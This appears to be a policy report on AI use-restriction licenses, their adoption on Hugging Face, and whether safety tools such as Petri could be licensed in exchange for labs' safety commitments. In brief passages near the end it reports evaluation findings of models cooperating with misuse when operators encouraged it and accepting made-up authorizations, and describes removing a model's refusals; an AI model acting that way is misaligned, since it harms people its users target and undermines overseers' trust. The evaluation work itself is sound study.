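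Unlike the GPL, the license has no clause that ends a user's rights for breaking its terms. Its only termination clause ends the patent license of a user who sues over patents in the model. CompVis also included an ordinary severability clause, so if a court struck out the list of forbidden uses, the user could argue that the permission survived without it. Version 2.1 of the Hippocratic License closed this gap.

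BigCode rewrote much of this for StarCoder. The table compares the two licenses.

| Term | Stable Diffusion (CompVis) | StarCoder (BigCode) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright grant | "Irrevocable" | The word is gone |
| Forbidden uses | A ban in a separate paragraph | Obeying the ban is a condition of the grant |
| Restrictions passed on to others | The same ones | The same, or similar ones with the same purpose |
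| Duty to make one's own users comply | Yes | No separate duty |
| Duty to update | Reasonable efforts | None |
| Documentation | No duty to pass it on | Pass it on, and document any changes equally well |
| Effect of suing over patents | Patent license ends | All rights in the model end |

Most of these changes favor the user, and companies had asked for some of them. Their lawyers had trouble matching the fixed list with restrictions already in their contracts and feared having to rewrite them, according to the OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023). A BigCode task force tested draft clauses against real commercial contracts to find the difficulties. The resulting terms let a company write the restrictions in its own words as long as they achieve the same purpose.

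A safety tool license could borrow this idea. If a lab could satisfy twenty tool makers with one framework in its own words, it would have less reason to avoid their tools. But somebody has to decide whether the lab's wording achieves the purpose, and BigCode's license doesn't appoint anyone to do so.

### Following the ban on medical advice

Suppose a university releases a language model under BigScience's (2022) general license, which forbids using it "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". A start-up trains the model further on its own data and sells the result to clinics as a chatbot. The chatbot is a derivative of the model, so the start-up's contract with each clinic must include the ban. The chatbot then answers a patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets.

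The clinic is in breach because it used the model to provide medical advice. The patient probably isn't, having only asked a question. The start-up's position is harder to judge, because the license says the start-up must "require" its users to comply. It put the ban in the contract, but it also sold a chatbot to clinics and could guess what patients would ask.

Kyle Mitchell, the lawyer who criticized the Hippocratic License for relying on outside documents, found the same passage hard to interpret in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. He points out that the start-up has to make the restrictions enforceable, but the license doesn't say by whom. Perhaps only the start-up can sue the clinic, or perhaps the university can too, or a patient who followed bad advice. It is also unclear whether the university can sue the start-up for failing to act. "Require" might mean only including a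 clause, or it might mean threatening violators and taking them to court. Mitchell says he could argue it both ways. He would also have written that users must "agree to" comply, since lawyers recognize those words as contract language.

Mitchell says a stronger license would clearly bind every user and oblige each developer in the chain to enforce the restrictions. Developers would have to report suspected violations to those above them in the chain, who could step in themselves. People harmed by a violation could sue. He thinks the existing text reads more like an acknowledgment of the problem than a serious attempt to stop abuse. BigCode left one of the unclear sentences out of its license. Its users must still pass on the restrictions when they share the model, but the license no longer says they must require their own users to comply.

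The ban's breadth is a separate problem. Under BigScience's wording, a doctor may not ask the model to interpret a blood test even if she checks every word of the answer. The StarCoder license forbids medical advice only if it is "intended to be a substitute" for a professional's. That wording permits the doctor's use, but whether a clinic may offer patients a chatbot depends on what the clinic intended, which is open to dispute.

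A third version, in the RAIL Initiative's license generator, forbids medical advice unless the system has the necessary accreditation. It makes exceptions for internal research under independent oversight and for use overseen by medical professionals, provided the technology also meets any compulsory certification or safety standard. This seems the best of the three, because an outsider can check whether a certificate exists. It also comes close to requiring a safety practice, though only for people who want to use the model in medicine.

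If the start-up believes it has fixed the model's medical errors, the RAIL Initiative advises it to ask the original developer for a separate license. That might work if the developer is a university with one popular model and only a few requests to handle. But if the developer was a research collaboration that has since disbanded, there may be nobody to answer.

### What 308 license writers chose

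McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers for a 2024 study, and none was content with ordinary open source terms. The researchers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it, and one said that writing a license was "not our expertise". The study recommended "standardized customization", meaning a fixed set of clauses plus optional ones. The RAIL Initiative put a tool of this kind online on March 13, 2024. Users say what they want to license and how openly, accept 10 mandatory clauses and choose from 15 optional ones.

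By May 16, 2025, about 14 months later, people had generated 308 licenses, excluding those with no name or with "test" in the name. McDuff and colleagues report in their 2025 study of these licenses that more than half covered a model and nearly half covered source code. The most common type allowed only research use. Some licenses covered real products, including language models from the chipmaker AMD and a 3D model from the games company Roblox.

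The mandatory clauses appear in every license because the tool inserts them, so their 100 percent share says nothing about what people wanted. Only the optional clauses reveal a choice:

| Optional clause forbids | Share of licenses |
|---|---|
| Deceiving others, including hiding a system's known dangers from end users | 25% |
| Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | 24% |
| Breaking any law | 23% |
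| Harassment, threats or bullying | 21% |
| Spreading personal data that could harm someone | 20% |
| Malware and similar attacks | 19% |
| Discrimination in jobs, credit, housing and the like | 18% |
| Publishing machine-generated content without saying so | 18% |
| Harming a person's reputation | 18% |
| Building military or nuclear weapons | 17% |
| Academic dishonesty | 17% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |
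| Activities that risk death or injury, or involve controlled substances | 14% |
| Medical advice that no human has checked | 14% |
| Inciting or promoting violence | 13% |

No optional clause appeared in more than a quarter of the licenses. Licenses included fewer than three optional clauses on average, and about half of the users didn't customize the clauses. Many people evidently found the default list good enough or didn't want to think about it further, so whoever writes the default has a great deal of influence. Judging by these figures, if a safety commitment were one of fifteen boxes to tick, most tool makers would probably leave it unticked.

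Few people chose the clauses on death and injury, and McDuff and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to imagine a text generator causing either. A simpler explanation for the optional medical and weapons clauses is that they add little to the mandatory list, which already restricts medical advice and bans use for weaponry or warfare.

#### Does similar wording show agreement?

The same study measured how much the clauses in different licenses overlap by counting the pairs of consecutive words they share. Most licenses shared at least 10 percent of their pairs with at least one other license, and some were almost identical. McDuff and colleagues interpret this overlap as a community consensus on which clauses are needed.

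The overlap is stronger evidence of copying than of consensus. BigScience adapted its general license from BLOOM's, and the Stable Diffusion and StarCoder licenses both descend from it. Their drafters may have kept a clause because they agreed with it, or because removing it would have required more legal work. The generator then took its clauses from existing licenses and offered them to others. Comparing word pairs also picks up legal boilerplate that has nothing to do with ethics.

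The harassment clauses in the Llama and Gemma policies are better evidence of a shared norm because they share fewer words. Two large companies wrote about the same problem in their own language, which suggests that both took it seriously, or at least saw a legal or reputational risk in it. But as the restaurant review showed, two policies can address the same topic and still forbid different things.

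#### The IEEE standard

The RAIL movement also has a formal standard, IEEE 2840-2024, the *Standard for Responsible AI Licensing*. The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, began work on it in September 2019 as project P2840. Its standards body, IEEE SA (2024), approved the text on November 12, 2024. The standard came out in May 2025 and is in force.

IEEE's standard for responsible AI licensing describes the nature of the "required clauses" that a compliant license must contain, according to its accompanying summary (IEEE, 2025). Licensors may add other clauses and must define what counts as a derivative work. The standard recommends, but does not require, putting "RAIL" in the license's name. The project's stated scope ruled out requiring any specific legal text (IEEE, *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing*, 2024). Compliant licenses can therefore differ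 in wording, so a company's lawyers will have to read each one. These licenses are much less uniform than the MIT license, which lawyers already know well.

The standard is voluntary and covers the "dimensions of use" of a particular system, which the summary explains as its capabilities, consequences and areas of application. A requirement to publish a safety framework would fall outside that scope. A nonprofit could perhaps add a clause requiring one, but it would have to write the clause with little help from the standard.

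### Are licenses the wrong place to start?

Leigh Dodds (2022), in *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, agrees that licensing has a role but thinks its advocates rely on it too much. Some of his objections apply to any license, such as that bad actors will ignore it. He also argues that by the time a developer discovers a misuse, most of the harm may already have happened, and withdrawing permission doesn't repair it. New kinds of harmful use may appear after release, and restrictions added then wouldn't bind people who accepted the old terms.

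Dodds also criticizes one of the example clauses in the 2020 paper, which forbids spreading "untrustworthy information" and requires the licensee to take "countermeasures" on discovering that this is happening. He asks who decides what is untrustworthy and what counts as a countermeasure. He adds that a badly phrased restriction could discourage beneficial uses. The clause doesn't follow the paper's own advice to avoid words like "evil" and use objectively verifiable criteria.

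He also points out that researchers often can't choose a license, because their university owns the work or their funder expects a standard open one. This could matter a good deal for safety tools, since many people who build evaluation tools work at universities and might need permission from their employer or funder before asking a lab for any commitment.

Dodds calls licenses "a sticking plaster". He would rather regulate powerful AI models the way governments regulate medicines and pesticides, with supervised trials before wide release. Licenses for specific users and applications could come afterwards.

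Proponents reply that governments move too slowly for regulation to be enough. McDuff and colleagues concede that regulation is the best way to deal with a technology's long-term effects, but say it leaves a gap in the short term, when much stronger models come out every month. They also argue that general laws fit individual models badly. An error-prone translation program is harmless for a tourist but dangerous in a hospital, and its developer knows this before any legislator does. They respond to the objection about vagueness by pointing to the core of standard clauses, which lawyers would have to learn only once.

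The argument about individual models is stronger, because it would hold even if legislatures worked quickly. But it supports specific clauses like the one for the weather model, and a standard list makes clauses more general. The argument that legislatures are slow weakens wherever one passes a law. BigCode's drafters seem to have expected this, since the OECD reports that they wrote their restrictions with the European Union's planned AI Act in mind.

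Proponents have also made modest claims about enforcement. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each developer's discretion and claims only that the restrictions deter misuse, because a developer could choose to enforce them. That possibility may not deter anyone if the developer is a small project with no lawyers. The 2020 paper on behavioral use licensing acknowledged this problem and suggested that developers share a public list of violations and get free legal help to pursue repeat offenders together.

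### Duties to act

McDuff and colleagues examined 77 clauses from seven licenses, planning to classify the ways licenses restrict people. They dropped the plan because nearly all the clauses just prohibit a use. Prohibitions suit a model that strangers will download, since most users can comply by doing nothing.

A few clauses require more of licensees. One of the generator's mandatory clauses allows fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights only if the user discloses the effect and offers an appeal. The most popular optional clause treats failing to tell end users about a system's known dangers as deception. The 2020 paper suggested that a license could require annual audits or regular reports where misuse would be hard to detect, though the audits would check how the licensee uses the licensed work.

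BigCode's documentation rule is the license term closest to a safety practice. Anyone who shares StarCoder must keep its documentation, such as the model card, which briefly describes the model's intended uses and limits. Anyone who shares a modified version must add documentation "of the same or better quality" about the changes. According to the OECD page, the drafters took the idea from open source licenses that require people to pass on a copy of the license, and hoped it would raise standards along the chain of developers.

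None of these licenses requires a developer to adopt a safety policy for models unrelated to the licensed work. If one of BigCode's competitors builds a coding assistant from StarCoder and sells it, the competitor has to document the assistant. But the license doesn't require a model card or safety tests for a much larger model that the competitor trained itself. The competitor also doesn't have to document the assistant if only its own programmers use it, because the duty begins when somebody shares the model.

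An audit program's license could similarly require a lab that tests a model with the program to publish the results before releasing that model. Because this duty is tied to the use of the tool, it would depart less from existing licenses than requiring a company-wide framework would. But it would also give a lab that expected embarrassing results a reason not to run the test.

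## Who adopts restrictive AI licenses and who abandons them

Licenses with behavioral-use clauses spread quickly after Stable Diffusion adopted one in 2022 but have since lost ground to ordinary open source licenses. Several prominent publishers have dropped their use restrictions. Most of the restrictions that developers added in 2026 protect their revenue.

### Counting licenses on Hugging Face

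Nearly all the figures come from the main website for sharing AI models, run by Hugging Face, the company behind BLOOM. Uploaders can label each model with a license, and researchers count the labels.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, found 209 models under RAIL licenses in September 2022, or 1 percent of licensed models. The number rose to 4,035 (10 percent) in January 2023 and 41,700 (24 percent) in January 2024, when only the Apache license covered more models. Image generators were the most common type of RAIL-licensed model because so many people had built on Stable Diffusion.

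When McDuff and colleagues counted again in 2025, RAIL licenses covered 12.1 percent of almost 650,000 licensed models, compared with 61.5 percent for open source licenses. The analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models for *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) and found that almost 70 percent had no license. Among the licensed models, OpenRAIL was the third most common license, behind Apache and MIT.

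| Date | Licensed models | Behavioral-use licenses | Open source licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 174,163 | 24.0% RAIL, plus 2.0% Llama 2 | 55.6% (Apache and MIT only) |
| May 2025 | Almost 650,000 | 12.1% | 61.5% |
| May 2026 | Almost 1 million | OpenRAIL third, with Llama and similar licenses counted separately | Over two thirds |

These studies classify licenses differently. The 2024 paper lists Llama 2's license separately from RAIL, while the 2025 paper counts every license with behavioral-use clauses as a RAIL. Under the wider definition, the share was at least 26 percent in January 2024, so it fell by more than half in 16 months. However, about a quarter of the licensed models in 2025 belonged to neither group, and some of them may have had restrictive custom licenses that the count missed.

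The number of restricted models still nearly doubled, to roughly 78,000 in 2025 (12.1 percent of 650,000 licensed models), but the total number of licensed models almost quadrupled. McDuff and colleagues describe this as increasing adoption, although the share of models with restrictions fell.

RedMonk's scan can't extend the series because it separates OpenRAIL from licenses written for a single model family, such as Llama's. It does show that behavioral-use licenses of every kind made up less than a third of licensed models, since more than two thirds had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative and the rest included Creative Commons and commercial licenses. RedMonk also warns that some labels are wrong. For example, some uploaders put an Apache label on models they had trained using Llama, which Llama's terms do not permit.

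Counting models also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a famous release. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5 percent of repositories received 99.2 percent of downloads in the first eight months of 2026. RAIL licenses ranked only fourth by downloads in January 2024, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026), an analysis by the software vendor MoClaw, found that 71.5 percent of the 1,000 most downloaded models of 2026 had permissive licenses, including the 49 percent that used Apache.

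For a safety tool, the biggest problem with all these counts is that they record who offers a license rather than who agreed to one after weighing its terms. Many of the 41,700 models are variants of Stable Diffusion and had to keep its restrictions. An audit program's terms would not spread this way, because the models it tests are not derived from it.

### The Allen Institute's impact reports

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2, more recently Ai2) in Seattle launched its ImpACT licenses in 2023, which forbade some uses and also required people to report on what they built. Alvaro Herrasti, an institute researcher, had pitched a "software license for the common good" at its hackathon the year before, according to GeekWire.

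A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists rated each model or data set as low, medium or high risk. People could use a high-risk work and build on it internally, but could not share it or anything they made from it. They could share what they made from a medium-risk work, and if the work was low risk, they could share the original too. The institute exempted code from the ImpACT terms and released it under ordinary licenses such as Apache 2.0, so the terms would not have applied to an audit program of its own.

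Under AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), anyone about to release a model or data set derived from the institute's work first had to tell AI2 what it was for in a Derivative Impact Report, which AI2 could publish. AI2 designed the form to take only a few minutes. To protect people who answered honestly, the license ended immediately for any licensee who sued someone over the contents of that person's report.

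A licensee who broke the terms had 30 days to fix the breach. If the breach involved a forbidden use and the licensee did not fix it, AI2 could post a prominent notice naming the violator. This penalty was cheap for a small organization to impose because it required no lawsuit. According to GeekWire, the public reports were also meant to help outsiders spot and report violations.

One restriction came close to requiring a safety practice. It banned fully automated decision-making unless the licensee had done the necessary checks and set up safeguards "in accordance with industry best practices". A lab's lawyers could reasonably find it unclear which practices this wording required.

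The institute released Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models, under an ImpACT license in August 2023. On April 15, 2024, it moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a license that requires little more than attribution. People who already had the data could use it under the new terms, and those who had applied ImpACT terms to their own derivatives could remove those terms.

*Making a switch* (Ai2, 2024) attributes the license change to feedback from researchers. Researchers had used Dolma in unexpected ways, such as predicting which data closed models might have been trained on, building multilingual models and testing cheaper training methods. Ai2 concluded that these uses needed "a more flexible license".

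The low-risk license forbids none of those three uses, so the bans were probably not the obstacle. The requirements to file reports and pass on the license terms seem more likely to have been, although this is an inference. A researcher who trained a model on Dolma also could not easily tell whether these requirements applied. AI2's summary treats any model trained on its data as a derivative, while the license text covers only what US copyright law would regard as derived from the data.

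AI2 dropped the impact report requirement for Dolma within eight months, even though it had asked only for a short form. This suggests that a research community will tolerate little paperwork, and a frontier safety framework takes far more work to write. The case is poor evidence on whether impact reports work, because AI2 did not announce how many it had received or whether it had ever named a violator.

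### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

In 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA included a safety condition in the license for many of the AI models it publishes. It later moved to licenses without one.

| Date | License | Rule on guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| June 14, 2024 | Open Model License | None, though it encourages users to reduce bias and harm |
| April 28, 2025 | Open Model License | Disabling or weakening a guardrail ends the user's rights |
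| October 24, 2025 | Open Model License | The same, unless the user has a substantially similar guardrail |
| December 15, 2025 | Nemotron Open Model License | Permissive license for Nemotron models |
| April 2, 2026 | Open Model Agreement | None |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1, announced for future releases of four model families | Permissive license |

NVIDIA's *Open Model License Agreement* of June 2024 only encouraged good practice and banned illegal uses. Under the April 2025 version, users who bypassed, disabled or reduced the efficacy of a "safety guardrail" in the model automatically lost their rights, with no warning and no time to fix the problem. On a plain reading, a developer who trained the model further on chemistry papers would have lost the license if the model then refused fewer dangerous requests, even if the developer hadn't meant to weaken the guardrail.

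NVIDIA's October 2025 version softened this rule by letting a user remove a guardrail if there was a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A hospital, for example, might replace a blanket refusal to discuss drug doses with a filter that allowed those questions only from its doctors. The license did not specify who would decide whether the replacement was similar enough.

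This clause is the closest a large company's license has come to the proposed exchange, because it made permission depend on keeping a safety measure in place. The October version also allowed for differences between users, much as BigCode lets companies write its restrictions in their own words. But it applied only to NVIDIA's models, so a licensee could still run other companies' models without guardrails.

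NVIDIA's *Open Model Agreement* (2026) contains no guardrail clause. It also drops the older license's requirement to follow NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms and makes the permission "irrevocable" rather than revocable. NVIDIA removed the termination rule about safety but kept the one that discourages lawsuits over its models, so a user who sues somebody for copyright or patent infringement over the model still loses the license.

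The new agreement covers only works that carry its notice, so any model that NVIDIA still distributes under the October 2025 text keeps the guardrail clause. The Nemotron family had a separate license by then. ScanCode LicenseDB classes NVIDIA's Nemotron license (2025) as permissive and links it to a content-safety model, so NVIDIA has released at least one safety tool under a permissive license.

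The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the last step, in which NVIDIA would adopt OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license that the foundation maintains and that was written for AI models. NVIDIA would use it for future releases of Nemotron and of its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T and Ising models, which include systems for robotics and quantum computing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), released in August, uses this license.

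Neither organization mentioned guardrails when explaining the move. Kari Briski, a vice president at NVIDIA, said the company was helping to establish "a simpler, more consistent standard". The Linux Foundation said organizations wanted an alternative to restrictive terms and fragmented legal frameworks.

User complaints may have contributed. *NVIDIA Updates Nemotron 3 122B License, Removes Deployment Restrictions*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that the guardrail rule and what it calls "rug-pull" clauses had made one Nemotron model unattractive before NVIDIA changed its license. This is weak evidence of the company's motives. NVIDIA may also have changed the license because it is mainly a chipmaker and gains when more people run AI models under any license, but this too is an inference.

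### From use restrictions to revenue restrictions

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has made the clearest move away from behavioral-use clauses. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a 2025 study done with the Open Source Initiative, records that DeepSeek's earlier model license forbade military use, harassment, discrimination and several other uses, in wording close to BigScience's. DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model under the plain MIT license in 2026. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, first limited its models to non-commercial research, then asked companies to register, and has used the MIT license for its flagship models since GLM-4.5.

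Other Chinese developers have added a different kind of restriction. The fullest account is *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open source models no longer want everyone to use them for free"), a 2026 article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The table combines its findings with those of the 2025 study.

| Model | License | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August 2026) | MIT | None |
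| GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026) | MIT | None |
| gpt-oss, from OpenAI (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen3.8-Max, from Alibaba (2026) | Custom | Companies with revenue over $50 million need an agreement to sell access to the model or to offer a coding or office assistant |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI (July 2026) | Custom | Companies with revenue over $20 million need an agreement to sell access to the model |
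| MiniMax M3 (June 2026) | Custom | Products that earn over $20 million a year need permission |
| Gemma, from Google (as of October 2025) | Custom | Google's prohibited use policy |
| Llama 4, from Meta (as of October 2025) | Custom | Meta's acceptable use policy, a user limit, and no rights to multimodal models for people or companies based in the EU |
| Grok 2, from xAI (as of October 2025) | Custom | xAI's acceptable use policy, and no use for training other general-purpose models |

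The 2025 study found that companies generally put custom licenses on their flagship models and open source licenses on smaller or older ones. Alibaba, for example, restricts its largest Qwen model but not a smaller one. Google had 638 models under Apache and 329 under Gemma's terms at the time of the study's count. OpenAI was the only company in the study with no custom license on its open models.

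Moonshot AI tightened its license terms in about a year. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license with one added requirement, that products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name (Moonshot AI, 2025). Willison points out that Moonshot AI no longer calls its license "modified MIT" for K3. Large companies that sell access to K3 now also need a separate agreement.

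Moonshot's motive is commercial. It was seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would make from K3, according to reports cited by Huxiu. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* cites reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines because of the computing cost. Developers like Moonshot reach business customers mainly through the big cloud companies.

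Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Huxiu's figures suggest that this isn't true in China, where the largest independent reseller earned only about $7.7 million in 2025, so the rule there mainly affects the big technology companies.

Two of the newer licenses include something like a safety commitment. Grok 2's terms make users responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". The terms let users decide what is appropriate, so a breach would be hard to prove.

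The other license is for H3, a video model from MiniMax. It excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, but organizations there can apply for permission if they promise to take suitable compliance measures. As in the exchange proposed for safety tools, a developer gets access by making a promise about its own practices. But MiniMax's stated reasons concern its own legal risks. A company representative linked the US exclusion to a lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and the company said that regulation in the other places was still changing.

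### Why restrictions come and go

The default licenses of a few large publishers probably explain most of the changes in the Hugging Face counts. RAIL licenses spread after Stable Diffusion, and their share fell as Qwen, most of whose models have an Apache license, grew. By late 2026 people had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. All behavioral-use licenses together covered less than half that number of models in May 2025. If most people who built on Qwen kept its license, the RAIL share could have halved without anyone changing their mind about use restrictions. No study has tested this directly.

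OpenUK observes that companies build most of the leading models alone and publish them as finished products. One company can therefore change the terms for a whole family of models. A nonprofit that owns a popular safety tool could change its terms just as freely, but the change would affect only that tool.

Competition better explains why publishers choose permissive terms. Huxiu argues that a complicated license burdens users, who can switch when a model of similar quality is available under the MIT license. Such alternatives exist even among the strongest models. Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each solved 69 percent of the tasks in a software engineering test, according to the same Chinese news report. The licenses for Zhipu's flagship models have had no revenue limit since GLM-4.5.

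A company that earns money in other ways can also more easily afford permissive terms. On the day DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT license, it announced that its own service would charge up to 350 percent more for the model at peak hours. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, believed that outside companies could not match its running costs. A nonprofit that gives away its audit program has no such income, but it also has no revenue to protect with a restrictive license.

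User complaints are the best-documented reason for individual reversals. AI2 cited them when it changed Dolma's license. MiniMax released M2.7 in April 2026 under a license that banned commercial use without written permission. Two months later, the license for M3 allowed commercial use in smaller products, requiring only that they display the model's name and that MiniMax be notified once. Some users thanked the company for listening to their feedback. The effects of complaints and competition are hard to separate, though, because a publisher has more reason to listen when its users can switch to a competitor.

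There is less evidence on legal cost. One developer whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed had avoided modifying an existing license because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart. The Linux Foundation promotes OpenMDW partly as a way to simplify compliance. But demand for a new standard license seems modest so far, and most developers who want a simple one already have MIT or Apache. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post on the license's own website, counts 48 groups of models from 12 publishers.

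A safety condition might avoid some of this resistance by following the model of Moonshot's terms, which place almost no restrictions on individuals, researchers and companies that use the model internally, and require a separate agreement only from a few large companies that can afford lawyers. An audit program could likewise be free for everyone, with only developers above a certain revenue required to publish a framework. Its license still wouldn't meet the definition of open source, but the researchers who complained about licenses like AI2's would have much less reason to object.

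## Why a lab would accept or refuse the condition

An AI lab asked for a safety commitment will weigh the burden of the commitment against what it would lose by going without the tool. At present it would usually lose little, because most of the best-known safety tools are free to every developer, including those that have made no commitment.

### The free alternatives

| Tool | What it does | Owner or maintainer | License | Known users |
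|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Audits a model in simulated scenarios | Meridian Labs | MIT | Anthropic, Meta, xAI, UK AI Security Institute |
| Inspect | Runs and records tests of many kinds | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | MIT | METR, Apollo Research, other government bodies |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Classifies content under a policy the user writes | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro, as early testers |
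| Llama Guard | Labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe | Meta | Meta's Llama license, with its acceptable use policy | NVIDIA, which built an earlier safety model on it |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | Labels content as safe or unsafe | NVIDIA | Nemotron Open Model License | – |
| PyRIT | Automates attacks on a model to find its faults | Microsoft | MIT | Microsoft's own red team |
| SimpleAudit | Scores models against each other on safety | Simula and SimulaMet | Open source | Norwegian Directorate of Health, which helped to develop it |

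Some of these licenses restrict use, but none of the seven tools requires a conduct commitment. Llama Guard comes with Meta's list of forbidden uses, and the license database entry for NVIDIA's model links to Google's Gemma terms, which suggests that Google's restrictions also apply to it.

Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), a package page from September, shows that the institute still updates Inspect under the MIT license. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed code and that a companion collection holds over 200 ready-made evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has built a testing platform on Inspect. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind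 and the developer of Grok as adopters.

*Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes how Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, switched from its own evaluation framework to another organization's after a three-month trial. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of test samples with its own framework. But Inspect's developers were likely to add features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure spaces for running AI agents, and a common framework would make it easier to share tests with partners. In return, Apollo expected weeks of work to move its old tests, less control over design, and longer waits for new features.

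Apollo was initially skeptical of Inspect, although it was free and came without conditions. A lab with its own working tools would have the same doubts about a conditional tool, and its lawyers would also have to review the commitment.

### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Petri is the closest existing match for the proposal's audit program. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. One AI model, the auditor, acts it out with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript for behavior such as deception. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess each of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. SourceForge's *Inspect Petri* lists Petri's license as MIT.

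Two of Anthropic's competitors also use Petri. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an internal audit tool "built off of Petri 2.0". Petri's MIT license let xAI adapt it without publishing the changes. xAI found that Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32 percent of tests where the operator's instructions encouraged it, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes running about 1,400 scenarios through Petri. The model failed 8.86 percent of the 237 scenarios in which two of Meta's principles conflicted and one clearly took priority, most often after accepting a made-up authorization.

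Both companies already test their models under published safety frameworks. If Petri's license had required a framework, they could have accepted it without changing anything. A stricter condition might have changed their conduct, but it might also have led xAI to build its audit on something else.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that makes evaluation tools, and released the third version at the same time. It wanted Petri to be independent of any AI lab so that others in the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the transfer to its earlier gift to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. IT Brief New Zealand relates the move to a wider debate about whether developers should control tests of their own systems. Petri is now a joint project of Meridian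 Labs and AISI's red team, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

The transfer matters for conditional licensing because a lab has good reason to distrust a competitor's conditions. If Anthropic had required xAI to publish a framework in return for Petri, xAI could have called the requirement an attempt to slow a rival down. A nonprofit could make the same request more credibly. But Meridian Labs would risk the neutrality that the transfer was meant to provide, because it would have to judge companies' policies as well as provide a test for their models. It also couldn't add a condition to the copies that labs already have under the MIT license, and anyone could keep developing those copies.

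### A release that nobody can withdraw

ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open source safety tools, does nearly the opposite of conditional licensing. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that decides whether text breaks a given content policy. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model part of a commons that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". In the same announcement, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says safety tools should be available for all to study, modify and reuse.

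The promise has a legal and a practical basis. The Apache 2.0 license grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission, as long as the user follows its terms. Once people have downloaded the model's files, OpenAI can't take them back. The promise covers only the existing release, so OpenAI could still stop maintaining the model or release the next version under different terms.

Because the license is permanent, a lab that breaks a promise keeps the tool, so the license lacks the bargaining power that a conditional one needs. But users don't have to worry that the terms will change. The license also affects other tool makers, since a nonprofit that wants to attach a commitment to a new content classifier now has to compete with one that will stay free.

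A licensed tool could still compete on quality. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) concedes that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which can also be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. A fast classifier for a specialized danger, trained on examples only experts can label, would therefore offer something gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't.

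Audit tools also have close substitutes for some jobs. Simula's *SimpleAudit* describes its tool as a simpler alternative to Petri and estimates that Petri uses about 1.7 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for). *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) ran the same checks on Petri and SimpleAudit, including whether each could distinguish a safe model from a copy with its refusals removed. At least one of Petri's 38 default scores did this almost perfectly. A lab that only needs to compare two models could probably use either tool, though Petri is better suited to searching for problems that nobody has thought of yet.

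### What a lab would pay for a tool

A simple model shows how these alternatives limit what a tool maker can ask. Let *V* be the value of the tool to the lab, and let *S* be the net value of the lab's best substitute, after subtracting what it costs to build or adopt. *S* is at least zero, because the lab can always go without. Let *C* be the expected cost of the commitment. If the lab accepts, it gets *V* − *C*. If it refuses, it gets *S*. It therefore accepts only if

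*C* ≤ *V* − *S*.

Suppose the tool is worth $10 million to the lab, and the lab's engineers could build an equally good one for $3 million, for a net value of $7 million. The lab would then accept the condition only if the commitment cost it at most $3 million. If somebody releases a free rival worth $9 million, that limit falls to $1 million. These figures, like all the amounts in the table, are illustrative.

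| Best substitute | *S* | Most the commitment can cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million |
| Equal tool that costs $3 million to build | $7 million | $3 million |
| Free rival worth $9 million | $9 million | $1 million |
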